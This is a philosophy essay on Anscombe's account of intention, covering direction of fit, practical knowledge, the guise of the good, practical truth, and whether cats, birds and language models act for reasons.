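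The comparison only partly works. Anscombe says the man's statement is not true if there is a hole in the pipe, so the bystander does disagree with him about what is happening. She also admits the comparison with orders fails at the most important point. She thinks a person's account of what they are intentionally doing is a piece of knowledge, which an order is not.

### Belief and desire

Philosophers now describe the difference between the two lists as a difference in *direction of fit*, a phrase Anscombe did not use. As Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the detective removes a mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in his basket. In 1979 the British philosopher Mark Platts applied the idea to states of mind, in a passage that *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, by Archer, treats as the standard account. Platts wrote that beliefs aim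 at being true, and that we should discard the false ones. Desires aim at being realised, and a desire is not faulty just because it is not yet fulfilled. Instead, he wrote, "the world, crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires".

The word "should" needs explaining, and in 1987 Michael Smith offered an account that does without it. On his version, the difference is in how the two states tend to behave when it appears to someone that *p* is false:

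- A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence.
- A desire that *p* tends to persist, and disposes the person to make it the case that *p*.

For example, if a man believes there is milk in the fridge, he will normally stop believing it when he opens the door and sees none. If he wants there to be milk in the fridge, he will still want it when he sees none, and he may go to the shop.

Critics, including David Sobel and David Copp, objected that tendencies like these do not define the two attitudes. A straight stick looks bent in water, but people still believe it is straight. Smith could reply that the stick must appear bent in a stronger sense, in which the person is convinced that it is bent. But then the account uses belief to explain belief, and amounts to little more than the claim that people tend not to believe contradictory things. Desires do not always persist, either. A fickle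 football supporter may want her team to win the league but stop caring once it clearly can't. She would still have desires even if she were this fickle about everything she wanted.

Lloyd Humberstone refined the account in 1992 by appealing to intentions that people have about their own attitudes. He suggested that someone who believes that *p* has a background intention not to believe it if it is false. Someone who desires that *p* has a background intention that *p* be so, given that she desires it. This deals better with stubborn beliefs, because a man who clings to a discredited theory may still intend to believe only what is true, even though he carries out that intention badly.

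Humberstone's analysis deals less well with unwelcome desires. Müller's patient wants to kill her parents, but she does not intend that her desire be fulfilled. She goes to the psychiatrist to make sure that it isn't. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues that Humberstone's analysis has a problem similar to the standard one for Smith's, and proposes returning to a normative account. Another worry is that the analysis is circular, because intentions themselves have a direction of fit and so cannot be used to explain what a direction of fit is.

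A normative account has to say what should happen when a desire and the world do not match. Suppose a man on a diet wants a cream cake and walks past the bakery. He has made no mistake, and nobody ought to change the world so that he has a cake. If he had written "cream cake" on his shopping list and walked past without thinking, he would have made a mistake in performance. The list therefore resembles an intention much more than a desire. Even if the man's want gives him *some* reason to eat the cake, which his diet outweighs, as a defender could say, he does not go wrong by leaving an outweighed reason unsatisfied, whereas a false belief is always wrong, even if the person had excellent grounds for it.

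Wishes cause a different problem. Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, sets aside what the philosopher Tony Milligan calls helpless desires, such as the desire to fly like a bird or to change the past. People keep these desires when what they want appears not to be so, as Smith says of desires in general, but the desires do not dispose them to do anything. We can exclude helpless desires by saying that they are not really desires, as Anscombe in effect did, since by "wanting" she meant an attitude that moves people to try to get things. But this relies on a connection with action that direction of fit was supposed to explain.

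Something similar happens with belief. Assuming that *p* for the sake of argument, or fantasising that *p*, seems to belong with belief because it represents things as being a certain way. Yet nobody has to give up a fantasy on discovering that it is false. Archer concludes that philosophers have confused an attitude's direction of fit with its aim. He suggests that direction of fit is a matter of how an attitude can figure in inference. From "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, Professor Smith is away", it follows that Professor Smith is away. This does not follow if we replace the first sentence with "Shut the office door!", although both are about the door's being shut. Assumptions and even fantasies, unlike desires, can take the place of the statement in such an argument.

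Someone who wants the door shut can still reason from that end to pushing it, as Anscombe's grower reasons from the growth to XYZ. Her account of such reasoning needs no theory about how beliefs and desires tend to behave.

Kim Frost argues that no theory of direction of fit is correct, because such theories assume a single relation of fitting between mind and world that can be read in either direction, and there is no such relation. The shopping list gives his doubts some support, even if we leave desire out and compare only belief with intention. If the shop has no butter, the shopper can properly cross "butter" off his list, since changing one's plans to suit the circumstances is a normal part of acting well. But the detective cannot properly make his record accurate by slipping a packet of butter into the basket, because recording well does not involve changing the facts to suit the record.

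The claim that belief and desire are mirror images therefore goes well beyond what the list can support, but this does little damage to Anscombe's parallel. She compared a man's intention with a record of what he did to show that knowledge need not always be like the detective's. Her comparison of wanting with judgement was about pursuit, not about every state we call a desire.

### The cause of what it understands

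A woman opens a window. Someone in the next room asks what the noise is, and she answers, "I'm opening the window." She did not have to look at her hands or the window to know this. Anscombe calls such knowledge *non-observational*. Her first example of it is the way people know the position of their own limbs, such as whether a knee is bent. The term only rules out observation as the source of the knowledge, and a person can know that her knee is bent without yet knowing what she is doing.

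It is harder to see how knowledge without observation could extend to the window, which is outside the woman's body and which anyone in the room can look at to find out whether it is opening. Anscombe rejects the view that the woman knows without observation only what she intends or is trying to do, and has to look to find out what happens. She objects that this view splits what a person does from what happens. Her formula is "I do what happens". When the woman opens the window, her opening it and the window's getting opened are a single event, rather than one event in her mind and another in the wall.

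To show what practical knowledge is, Anscombe imagines a man who directs the construction of a building he can't see. He does this only by giving orders, and he gets no reports. He has to settle every point in the right order, using an imagination that she admits would have to be superhuman, and she says he knows what the building is like. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, thinks commentators have neglected this example, which works almost as a definition. Because the man neither sees the building nor works on it with his hands, the example isolates what makes him the builder, which is that he decides what is to be done next.

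The possibility of error does not turn everything a person knows into knowledge of a conditional. One could object that the man directing the building work knows only what the building is like *if his orders have been obeyed*. Anscombe replies with a simpler case, in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. It seems in order for her to say "This is what I am writing", without adding "if my intention is getting executed". Similarly, a misleading wrapper can deceive the detective, but he still writes "butter" and does not add "if this packet is what it looks like".

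But suppose that the chalk fails and no words appear. Anscombe says that the writer's knowledge would have been the same, and then asks how it can be knowledge of what happens. Commentators disagree about whether she accepts that the knowledge would have been the same. Özaltun thinks that Anscombe is stating an opponent's view. On this reading, the writer does not know what she is writing if nothing is getting written, and the case is unusual only in that her knowledge failed through a fault in the performance. Hubbs thinks that something does remain the same. In forming an intention, a person settles what would count as carrying it out, and she knows what goal she is pursuing, and that she is pursuing it, whether or not she succeeds.

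Özaltun's reading better preserves what Anscombe wanted. A person can know what she is aiming at when the chalk fails, but Hubbs extends this to intentions that never lead to any movement. Knowledge of an intention that one has done nothing to carry out is hard to distinguish from the purely inner knowledge that Anscombe thought insufficient.

Anscombe sums up her view in a formula from Aquinas: practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", while speculative knowledge is "derived from the objects known". Aquinas, whom Schwenkler quotes, illustrates the contrast with a house. Visitors get their knowledge from the house, but the architect's knowledge produced it. Aquinas was explaining how God can know the world without getting that knowledge from it, and he thought human makers know their works in a partly similar way.

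One way to read "cause" here is as a formal cause, the understanding that gives an action its order of means and ends. Schwenkler thinks this is right but incomplete. He mentions Wittgenstein's leaves, which the wind blows about while they think "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way". Even if the leaves always thought of the direction in which the wind then blew them, the agreement would be an accident. Their thoughts are not practical knowledge, because the thoughts have no effect on where the leaves go.

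Having the power to change something is not enough either. In one of Anscombe's cases, a man pushed down a bank is happy to go on sliding. He knows he is sliding, and perhaps he could stop, but he is only letting it happen. Schwenkler therefore adds that practical knowledge has to guide what the person does. If the shopper intends to buy butter and notices that the packet in his hand is margarine, he puts it back. If he had picked it up only to see what it was, he would just correct his belief about it.

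This also helps with Sarah Paul's question about the washer, which the man at the pump knowingly wears out without intending to. If someone told him that his poison had lost its strength, he would fetch fresh poison. But if he were told that the washer was a new kind that never wore out, he would go on pumping just the same, so his knowledge about the washer plays no part in guiding him. Schwenkler does not claim to fully explain the difference between what people intend and what they merely foresee, but this seems to be a large part of it.

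Guidance affects what happens, as an ordinary cause does. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on these sections of *Intention*, argues that Anscombe meant practical knowledge to be both a formal and an efficient cause of the action. On that reading, she disagrees with Davidson more about which cause matters than about whether there is one.

### Ten carbon copies

Davidson's best-known objection to Anscombe is about a man writing on a pile of paper interleaved with carbon sheets. He presses hard because he wants to make ten legible copies, but he doesn't know whether the pressure is getting through to the bottom sheet. Davidson says that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor confidently believes that he is. If this is right, people can do something intentionally without practical knowledge of it.

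Some philosophers reply that the man knows what he is doing under a narrower description. He knows that he is writing and pressing hard, and that he is *trying* to make ten copies. Özaltun lists several theories that limit the agent's knowledge to things such as her intention or what she is trying to do. The man surely knows these things, and nobody would say he was acting intentionally if he didn't know he was writing. But Anscombe's thesis covers every description under which an action is intentional. "Making ten copies" is one of them, since that is what the man would say if we asked why he was pressing so hard.

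Others reply that the action is still in progress, since people can be doing something they never finish, as Ruth was when her door jammed. Hubbs describes two more examples. In Thompson's, a hydrogen bomb destroys everything before the water reaches the cistern, but it remains true that the man *was* replenishing the supply. In Haddock's, a man writing on a blackboard would reach for new chalk if he saw that his had run out, and he would still be writing his sentence as he reached. The copier may be in the same position. If he checks the bottom sheet, finds it blank and goes over the words again, we can say he was making ten copies all along, and he could have known that from the start.

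This answer works when the man can check and try again, but not when he has only one chance, say because a clerk will take the form away as soon as he signs it. If the pen is marking only seven sheets, he is making seven copies, however broadly we understand "is making". Schwenkler notes that Anscombe herself limits such descriptions. When water is pouring out of a hole that the man at the pump can't see, she thinks we can say only as a joke that he is replenishing the supply.

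A defender of Anscombe's full thesis could deny that the copier succeeds intentionally. If he has no idea whether the tenth copy is coming out, perhaps it is partly luck when it does. Schwenkler finds this unintuitive, because we ordinarily expect less reliability of a person who does something intentionally than of a person who knows something. Schwenkler seems right about the copier. Pressing hard is a sensible way to make ten copies, and the copier has no reason to be surprised if it works. His supervisor could thank him for the copies without thinking he had just been lucky. The case differs from that of a beginner at darts who aims at the bullseye and hits it, since we may hesitate to say that she hit it intentionally.

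Schwenkler instead proposes weakening the requirement. God needs no help from the world to make what he has in mind, but human beings have to work with materials that may fail. Suppose that there are two identical pumps, one of which leads to a different house, and that the poisoner happens to have noticed only the right one. He correctly believes that he is filling his victims' cistern, but he could so easily have chosen the other pump that he hardly knows it. Schwenkler does not demand certainty, so if nine pumps out of ten led to the right house, the man's belief might well count as knowledge. Kenny had suggested that practical knowledge needs only a true belief, without any grounds, but then lucky guesses about one's own actions would count as knowledge.

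Schwenkler also thinks practical knowledge can depend on observation. Imagine that the poisoner knows the pipe often breaks, and has a gauge that shows how much poison is in the cistern. He sees the reading rise and so knows that he is poisoning the water. Anscombe would say he has practical knowledge of what he is doing and speculative knowledge of what is happening to the water. But he uses the gauge to guide his action, and would look for the fault if the reading stopped rising. For Schwenkler, this use makes the knowledge practical, even though the man got it by looking.

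This gives up a good deal of what Anscombe claimed, but it keeps her contrast between the shopper and the detective. The detective sometimes reads a gauge too, but he records what it shows, while the poisoner uses the reading to decide whether to pump harder. Schwenkler requires only that someone acting intentionally think she has at least a chance of doing what she intends, and the copier easily meets this condition.

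With this change, both the detective and the copier can succeed without knowledge. If the detective sees a yellow packet through a shop window and guesses that it is butter, his record may be correct even though he did not know what the man had bought. Similarly, when all ten copies come out, the copier has succeeded without having known that he was making them. Unlike the detective, he can respond to his doubt by pressing harder as well as by looking.

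## Whether wanting aims at the good as belief aims at the truth

Theories of direction of fit pair the truth of a belief with the fulfilment of a desire, because in both cases mind and world match. Anscombe pairs truth with goodness instead. She would find fault with a bank robber's end even if he fulfilled his desire by escaping with the money. There is nothing wrong with a gardener's end, however, if a late frost kills her flowers and leaves her desire unfulfilled.

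Two claims in this comparison are easily confused. The *guise of the good* is the thesis that whatever people want, they see as good in some respect. Anscombe's claim is that bad ends spoil practical reasoning as false premises spoil a proof. Her claim is about whether the ends are actually bad, however they appear to the person who wants them. A philosopher can accept either claim without the other. Kieran Setiya, for example, rejects the guise of the good but thinks that ethics sets the standards for practical reasoning, so he can still criticise a cruel man's reasoning.

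The claim that wanting aims at the good, known as the guise of the good, is older and more disputed than the claim that belief aims at the truth. Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, traces versions of it to Plato and finds others in Davidson and Anscombe.

### A saucer of mud

Suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thinks that if we took him seriously, we would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud comes from the river he grew up beside, or he likes the feel of it. If he rejects every suggestion and says a person can want anything at all, she thinks he is talking nonsense.

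He lacks a desirability characterisation, and reporting the want does not supply one. Archer notes that "I want a glass of water" usually satisfies someone who asks why you are going to the kitchen, which leads some philosophers to think that desires themselves provide reasons. But "I want a saucer of mud" has the same form and satisfies nobody. The first answer seems to work because we already know what is good about a drink of water.

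Tenenbaum uses another of Anscombe's examples to answer the possible objection that the oddity comes from the grammar, since "a saucer of mud" names a thing without saying what the man wants to do with it. In this example, someone hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. We know exactly what he is doing, but if he says he is doing it for no particular reason, we still cannot understand him. In a case of Tenenbaum's own, a woman says she is pumping water so that it will go another mile south, and we wait to hear more until she says that it will then reach children who have no clean water.

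In *The Intention of Intention*, Millgram (2026) uses the example of a man queuing at an amusement park to illustrate how a desirability characterisation ends the question "What for?". The man is queuing to get tickets, and he is getting tickets to ride the roller coaster, which he is riding because it is fun. Having fun is what gives the ride its point, not a further thing he does by means of the ride, in the way that he gets the tickets by queuing. We can still ask what sort of fun it is, and he may say that it is thrilling, but someone who asked what he wanted fun *for* would not have understood him.

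Anscombe's hardest case is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my good". She allows that someone might say the good of a thing is that it is bad. We can then ask, "And what is the good of its being bad?" Satan could answer that obedience to the good is slavish, and that he keeps his will free by choosing evil. Freedom is a form of good, so we can understand him even if he is wrong about how to be free.

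Her requirement is therefore weak. Satan can meet it without thinking that evil is good on the whole, and without being right to pursue it. But the good he names has to be a real form of good, and having mud for no further reason is not one. Millgram warns against trying to list everything that could serve as a desirability characterisation, which he compares to trying to list the possible premises of valid arguments.

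### A valid plan for murder

The man at the pump shows how the claim about bad ends works. He wants the household dead. If they drink the water, they will die. If the water is in their cistern, they will drink it. If he pumps, it will be in their cistern. So he pumps. His reasoning is valid, because these conditionals connect the pumping with the deaths. By the definition of soundness that Small draws from Anscombe's later essay, it is also unsound, because its objective is bad. We can compare it with some variations:

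| Case | Valid? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoner, as Anscombe describes him | Yes | No, because his end is bad |
| Someone has secretly replaced the poison with sugar | Yes | No, because his end is bad and one of his premises is false |
| He knows that this pump feeds a different house, and uses it anyway | No | No |
| A neighbour pumps clean water to a household that has none | Yes | Yes |

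A critic may say that the poisoner has made no mistake in reasoning, and that his wickedness is a matter for ethics. Anscombe can agree that the poisoner reasons flawlessly, because a false premise need not be a mistake in reasoning either, as when the laboratory mixed up the observer's soil samples.

A critic who rejects the comparison has to deny that ends can be bad in the way that premises can be false. Tenenbaum mentions two philosophers who give grounds for denying this. Hume held that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be mistaken. Hobbes held that people call good whatever they desire. On his view, the poisoner can call his end good, but we cannot use the word as a standard for correcting him.

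The poisoner also hopes that better people will govern once the household is dead. Suppose he is right. His further end is good and all his premises are true, yet he is still committing murder. We should assess every end in the series, because if we assessed only the last, we would have to call his reasoning sound. He pumps in order to kill, so killing is one of his ends, whatever he hopes will come of it, and it is a bad one.

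Given this answer, the comparison between goodness and truth has a limit. In a proof with true premises and valid steps, every intermediate conclusion is true, so nobody needs to check them separately. But someone who starts from a good end and has true beliefs about how to achieve it can still arrive at an intermediate end that is bad. A careful practical reasoner therefore has to check that each step is good, as well as the goal.

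### Wanting what is bad

In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker complained that philosophers overwhelmingly believed that "the good and only the good attracts" (quoted in Tenenbaum). Stocker thought both parts of this claim were wrong. A depressed man may recognize what is good about seeing his friends, eating well and getting back to work, and want none of it. Furious or envious people may want to harm someone without thinking any good will come of it.

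The depressed man is no problem for Anscombe, since she holds that no desirability characterisation compels anyone to want a thing. The wish to do harm is more of a problem. Tenenbaum discusses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player may not see anything good in doing so.

A common reply is that the want corresponds to an *appearance* of value. Hitting his opponent may look good to a player who knows that it is not, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. This explains how a want can persist against a person's judgement. But we need evidence that hitting his opponent looked good to the player, beyond the fact that he felt like doing it. Without such evidence, the reply assumes the guise of the good instead of defending it.

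Anscombe has a better reply, because wanting in her sense shows itself in trying to get something. If the player shakes hands and goes home, he had an urge to hit his opponent but did not want to. If he does hit his opponent, we can ask why, and he may say that he couldn't stand the man's smile or that it was his turn to make someone suffer. Such answers make the blow intelligible without justifying it. A writer who burns his friend's manuscript may say, "Now he knows how it feels." He sees the burning as getting even, and we understand why people want to get even.

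Defenders of the guise of the good have to be careful with such replies, or the thesis becomes empty. If the satisfaction of getting what one wants always counted as a good, the man with the mud could say that the mud would satisfy him. Relief can count as a good only if we can describe it apart from the want, for example as a release from tension.

David Velleman objected in 1992 that Anscombe's Satan is too tame. He chooses evil for the sake of freedom and glory, so at heart he still loves the good, whereas a real Satan would want evil because it is evil. Anscombe would have to say that we can understand such a Satan no better than the man who wants a saucer of mud. That seems wrong, because we know something about hatred, and a person who wants his enemy to suffer is much less baffling than one who wants mud. Her own account of motives helps to explain why, since she holds that "the notions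 of good and harm" are involved in revenge and gratitude. An act of hatred may be intelligible because the person sees it as *harm* to someone he hates. The saucer of mud shows that we have to be able to connect a want with something people recognise as good or bad, but not that everyone who acts from hatred sees some good in what he does.

Velleman also argued that young children can want things before they have any idea of goodness. How serious this objection is depends on what it means to see something as good. Joseph Raz says that people act intentionally because they *believe* that there is some good in their actions. Tenenbaum calls this the content version of the guise of the good, because goodness is part of what the person believes. On the attitude version, wanting something is itself a way of taking it to be good, just as believing something is a way of taking it to be true. A child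 who believes that the dog is outside takes this to be true without thinking about truth. If the attitude version is right, she can also want the dog to come in without thinking about goodness.

Anscombe's comparison of wanting with judging fits the attitude version better. But Velleman thought that to desire something is to take it as *to be brought about*, and that we need not mention goodness. The man who wants mud apparently takes his having it as to be brought about. To explain what is missing in his case, a defender of the attitude version has to return to the question "What for?".

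### Acting on a reason one does not think good

In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Setiya gives a different argument against the guise of the good. He thinks that a person who acts for a reason must have a view about what explains her action, but need not think that her reason is a good one. Suppose a woman goes back for the fourth time to check that she has turned off the stove. Asked why, she says that it might be on, but adds that this is no reason to go back, since she has just checked. Her first answer gives the reason she is acting on, even though she sees nothing in it that justifies going back.

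An Anscombean can point out that the woman's answer does mention something good, because if the stove were on, turning it off might prevent a fire. Her trouble is that she knows there is no real risk. Tenenbaum describes an example of Warren Quinn's in which the action lacks even this connection to something good. A man is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, although he has no interest in music, news or anything else about having a radio on. Quinn argues that this disposition does not make turning on a radio rational in any way. If acting for a reason required only an explanation that the person accepts, "because it was off" could be the man's reason, even though it makes no sense of what he does.

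Tenenbaum suggests that the man with the radios may not be acting intentionally at all. This goes too far, because the man knows he is turning on a radio, does it skilfully and would try another knob if the first did not work. Millgram treats actions done for no particular reason as exceptions to Anscombe's demand for a desirability characterisation, though he notes that she thinks we can still ask someone who says "I just want to" what is pleasant or interesting about it.

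Anscombe needs only the claim that people could not act intentionally if they never saw any point in what they did, and neither the radio example nor the stove example refutes it. We can understand the woman who checks her stove because people often check stoves for good reasons. But the claim Anscombe needs is about what people generally do, so it is weaker than the slogan that whatever is wanted is wanted as good.

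Some philosophers argue for a stronger thesis by starting from belief. According to Paul Boghossian, a person who infers a conclusion must take her premises to support it, since otherwise one thought would merely follow another. Hlobil, in *The Guise of Good Reason*, argues that the grounds for this requirement apply equally to practical reasoning. He concludes that anyone who acts as a result of practical reasoning takes her premises to give her a sufficient and undefeated reason for her action.

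Brunero's man who drives up 27th Street to a party he thinks he ought not to attend is a difficult case for this view. He takes his premises to support his choice of route, because he sees that no other street leads to the party, but he apparently thinks his reason for going is defeated. Boghossian's requirement makes it plausible that practical reasoners see their means as serving their ends. It takes a further argument to show that they must also see their ends as worth pursuing on the whole.

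### Where truth and goodness differ

It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both parts could be true. Tenenbaum uses this example, known as Moore's paradox, to illustrate how closely belief is tied to truth. If wanting were tied to goodness just as closely, "I'm doing this, but there is nothing good about it" should sound equally absurd. It sounds odd, but people say such things, for instance while eating a third slice of cake. They usually mean that they would do better to stop, not that nothing about the cake is attractive. The remark is therefore compatible with the guise of the good, though it suggests a looser connection than the one between belief and truth.

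Anscombe herself pointed out a difference: when a person has a true idea of a kettle, we ascribe truth to the idea, but when he wants a good kettle, we ascribe goodness to the kettle. Similarly, the fault in a false belief lies in the belief, but when someone wants a bad kettle, it is the kettle that is bad. Perhaps, then, a want can be at fault only by depending on a false belief about its object. The poisoner would still be open to criticism, but his bad end would count against his reasoning only because he is mistaken about that end.

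Another difference is that two incompatible ends can both be good, whereas two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true. Suppose a mother has one free afternoon and can either take her daughter to the fair or visit her sister in hospital. Tenenbaum would compare her desires with perceptual appearances, and her intention with a belief. The comparison partly works, because appearances can also conflict, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. But at least one of those appearances is misleading, while the mother may be right that both the fair and the visit are good. If she is, she gives up something good whichever she chooses.

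As a result, sound pieces of practical reasoning can't always be combined into a longer sound piece, as sound proofs can. The mother can reason soundly from her daughter's enjoyment to going to the fair, and from her sister's loneliness to going to the hospital, but she can't act on both conclusions. This weakens the parallel if we expect sound practical reasoning to settle what a person should do, but it doesn't undermine the claim that a bad end is a fault in practical reasoning, as a false premise is in a proof.

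Truth also leaves less choice than goodness. Nobody has to form a belief about how many leaves are on a tree, but once someone asks whether there are more than a thousand, at most one answer can be right. A question about what it would be good to do often has several right answers. In Millgram's example, someone who wants to avoid car accidents could give up driving or drive defensively. She cannot do both, but either would be sensible.

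Archer argues that a desire selects between competing courses of action, and that nobody has shown it to be a more rational guide than the toss of a coin. This is plausible when a person has two equally good options. A sudden preference for the bus over the bicycle may do no more than a coin would. But we also need to explain why some options are worth considering, and a preference differs from a coin here. If we tossed a coin to decide whether to fetch a saucer of mud and it came up heads, we would still see no point in fetching one.

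Goodness leaves us some freedom in what we pursue, so the parallel cannot be that an ideal agent must pursue what is good just as an ideal thinker must accept the true answer to a question she has asked. Anscombe, who held that the good takes many forms, never drew the parallel that way.

### Practical truth

Anscombe's later essay on Aristotle, *Practical Truth*, connects bad ends with falsehood more directly. Aristotle says that the business of practical thinking is "truth in agreement with right desire". Anscombe explains that truth in agreement with desire would be things being as someone wants them to be, and adding "right" means that the person rightly wants them to be that way. Practical truth is then truth that a person brings about by acting on a sound decision.

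In Anscombe's example, a woman writes her name on a piece of paper to sign a contract selling her car, so that bailiffs cannot seize it to pay a fine she thinks unjust. When she signs, she makes it true that she has sold her car. Her action has practical truth only if the descriptions under which she chose it are true of it, including the final one, "doing well".

Some people object that nobody can make truth, because whatever is true always was. If the woman signs today, then it was already true ten thousand years ago that she would. Anscombe replies that "*p*" and "it is true that *p*" are equivalent, so anyone who can bring it about that *p* can make it true that *p*. By signing, the woman also makes it *have been* true ten thousand years ago that she would sign. Anscombe admits that a falling branch that breaks a teapot also makes something true, but she thinks it pointless to say so,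 since the branch has not decided on anything and does not take itself to be doing well.

Practical falsehood occurs when a person wrongly believes that the action she has chosen is a case of doing well. Another of Anscombe's examples can illustrate this, although she uses it only to show that one act has many descriptions. A man signs a petition, and in doing so he supports a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation, keeps a promise, and avoids trouble with the conspirators who made him promise. He may be right that he is doing all of these things, but if he also thinks that he is doing well, he is wrong. A weak-willed man need not make this mistake, since he may know what doing well would be and fail to do it.

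Anscombe holds that wanting to do what is in fact doing badly does not amount to wanting to do well. Plato's Socrates would say instead that the man who signs the petition still wants what is good and is merely ignorant of what it is. Anscombe's view seems to conflict with *Intention*, where the good that matters for wanting is the good as the person conceives it, but the two works are about different questions. What the man sees in signing is enough to explain how he can want to do it, but not to make his will right.

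Practical truth requires a person to have a good end and to achieve it. The gardener whose flowers died in the frost had a good end but did not achieve it, and the successful bank robber achieved a bad one. This idea also answers the worry about the kettle, because it makes the robber's fault partly a false thought about what he is doing.

This answer depends on Aristotle's claim that wicked people believe they are doing well. But some people say, "I know it's a rotten thing to do, but I want the money." Anscombe can answer that they believe they are doing well *for themselves*. To show that this belief is false, however, she needs Aristotle's view that a wicked man who succeeds brings a great evil on himself. One can accept her account of validity and soundness without accepting that view.

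### "Why do you believe that?"

Anscombe uses the question "Why?" to mark out intentional action, but people ask it about beliefs too. *An Anscombean account of doxastic agency* proposes comparing how people talk about believing with how they talk about acting. If the two share some structure, this may explain why believing seems to be something we do, and the differences would explain why we do not believe things intentionally, the way we open windows.

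The similarities are considerable. If we ask the observer why she believes the plants will grow spectacularly, she can answer that there are XYZ in the soil. She can give this reason without studying her own behaviour. Pamela Hieronymi, whom the paper discusses, suggests why when she says that a belief embodies a person's answer to a question. The observer's belief is her answer to the question whether the plants will grow, and her reasons are whatever settled that question for her. A person can also answer with a mere cause, such as "I was brought up to think so", which explains the belief without giving her reason for it, just as "I was startled" can explain what someone did without giving their reason.

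But good answers about beliefs usually give evidence, unlike good answers about actions. Speaks gives the example of a person who intends to fail an exam. Her reason for failing on purpose can be evidence that she will fail, but only if we suppose that she intends to.

*An Anscombean account of doxastic agency* points out that, among answers to the question why someone is acting, Anscombe gives priority to those that mention a further objective. Such answers are out of place for belief. If a man is asked why he believes his business will recover and answers that he does so to keep up his spirits, he may have explained why he avoids looking at the accounts, but he has given no reason to think the business will recover.

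"For no particular reason" is also a better answer to "Why are you doing that?" than to "Why do you believe that?" It is a good answer from someone who is doodling, but if someone gave it as her answer for believing that the number of stars is even, we would doubt that she believed it. People hold many beliefs for which they can no longer give evidence, such as the date of a battle they learned at school, but they think they learned these things rather than picked them at random.

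If we keep asking "Why?" about a belief, the answers are usually other beliefs. The observer believes the plants will grow because they will feed on XYZ, and she believes that because XYZ are in the soil. Her answers end when she says she tested the soil herself and saw the result. If we keep asking the grower why she is digging, the answers are usually wider descriptions of what she is already doing. She is putting XYZ in the soil, feeding the plants, and growing a fine display for her mother's birthday. Her answers end when she says her mother loves flowers.

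## Whether animals and artificial systems act for reasons

Unlike the grower, who can say why she is digging, a cat crouching among her flowers with its eye on a bird can't say why it is crouching, although anyone watching could. If we ask a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, why it recommended one hotel over another, it will answer, but its answer may have nothing to do with what determined the recommendation.

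There are three main views about whether such beings act for reasons:

- Behaviour with an order of means and ends is enough, whatever produces it.
- Animals have intentions, which show in what they do, but they cannot express them. This was Anscombe's view.
- Acting for a reason takes practical knowledge of what one is doing and why, and some conception of the end as good.

### The cat and the bird

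Wittgenstein asks in the *Philosophical Investigations* what the natural expression of an intention is, and replies, "Look at a cat when it stalks a bird". Anscombe, who translated the book, objected that a cat's stalking no more expresses an intention than a stalling engine expresses the fact that the car will soon stop (Richter, 2020, *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*). She held that animals can have intentions but cannot express them, because the expression of intention is "purely conventional", which mostly means linguistic.

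Emotions differ from intentions because, as Aucouturier (2021) notes, Anscombe allows that emotions have a natural expression. A frightened child cries out, and later learns to say "I'm frightened" instead. "I'm going to catch the 10.15" does not replace a cry in this way. Richard Moran and Martin Stone, whom Richter discusses, explain that these words set a standard for what the speaker does, as the shopping list did for the shopper. If Ruth says that she is happy and an hour later she is sad, her mood has changed and nothing has gone wrong. If she says that she is going to catch the 10.15 and doesn't, then she has failed to do something, unless she was lying or has changed her mind.

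Still, the cat's crouching shows what it is up to, and could also be called an expression of intention. Mikel Burley suggests that "expression" is ambiguous, since a cat can display its intention but cannot choose to reveal it. Richter agrees, and adds that Anscombe never denied this. Gustafsson (2012), in *Anscombe on Animal Intention*, says that animals manifest intentions and language users express them. In a later paper he argues that a cat's behaviour is too closely bound up with its intention to express it. Ruth can say that she is going to York when she isn't, or intend to go next month and do nothing about it yet. The cat can do neither, because its intention to catch the bird exists only in its stalking.

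Anscombe returns to animals in section 47 of *Intention*, where she argues that the term "intentional" relates to a form of description of events. She says we apply such descriptions to cats because "we describe what further they are doing in doing something". The cat is stalking a bird *in* crouching and slinking along with its whiskers twitching. If we ask why it is crouching like that, we answer that it is stalking that bird: "see, its eye is fixed on it". The cat's behaviour has the same order as that of the man at the pump, who moved his arm in order to pump and pumped in order to fill the cistern. The question "Why?" applies to the cat, although people must both ask and answer it.

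Animals pose a difficulty for Anscombe. The man at the pump could say what he was doing and why if someone asked. She also held that an agent's knowledge of what he is doing gives the descriptions under which he is carrying out an intention. A cat cannot give any descriptions, so something else must make it true that it is stalking the bird rather than, say, sheltering from the wind.

### What settles an animal's intention

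In a later essay, "Under a Description", Anscombe imagines a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. The twig is smeared with bird-lime, a sticky substance for trapping birds. The bird intentionally lands on the twig but does not intentionally land in bird-lime, though there is only one landing. She thinks this means only that the bird wanted to land on the twig and did not want to land in the lime. It need not have any thoughts about descriptions. She writes that the fact "that the bird is not a language-user has no bearing on this".

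Moran and Stone say that we supply the description of the bird's behaviour ourselves, choosing one that makes sense of it given what the bird is after. Gustafsson objects that this is circular, because the question was how anyone can tell what the bird is after. Moran and Stone also say that a cat's movements indicate only what it actually goes on to do. Richter points out that this cannot be right if the cat goes on to walk into a trap. A dog that barks up an empty tree has made a mistake, so there must already be something that would have counted as getting it right. If nothing in the dog's behaviour determined what that was, Gustafsson says, animal intention would be a piece of "anthropomorphic fiction".

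Gustafsson's own solution is biological. He thinks that when we say the bird landed in order to peck at seed, we rely on the idea that pecking at seed is good for birds of its kind. Richter gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone may see that a bird is pecking at seed without knowing its species. A dog may plainly be chasing a ball, which does dogs no particular good, or trying to eat chocolate, which can poison it. And a description under which an action is unintentional need not mention anything harmful. If I withdraw money from the nearest cash machine, which happens to be the second ever installed in the city, I am not intentionally using the second one installed, even though its history does me no harm. Richter concludes that we can often just see what an animal is trying to do.

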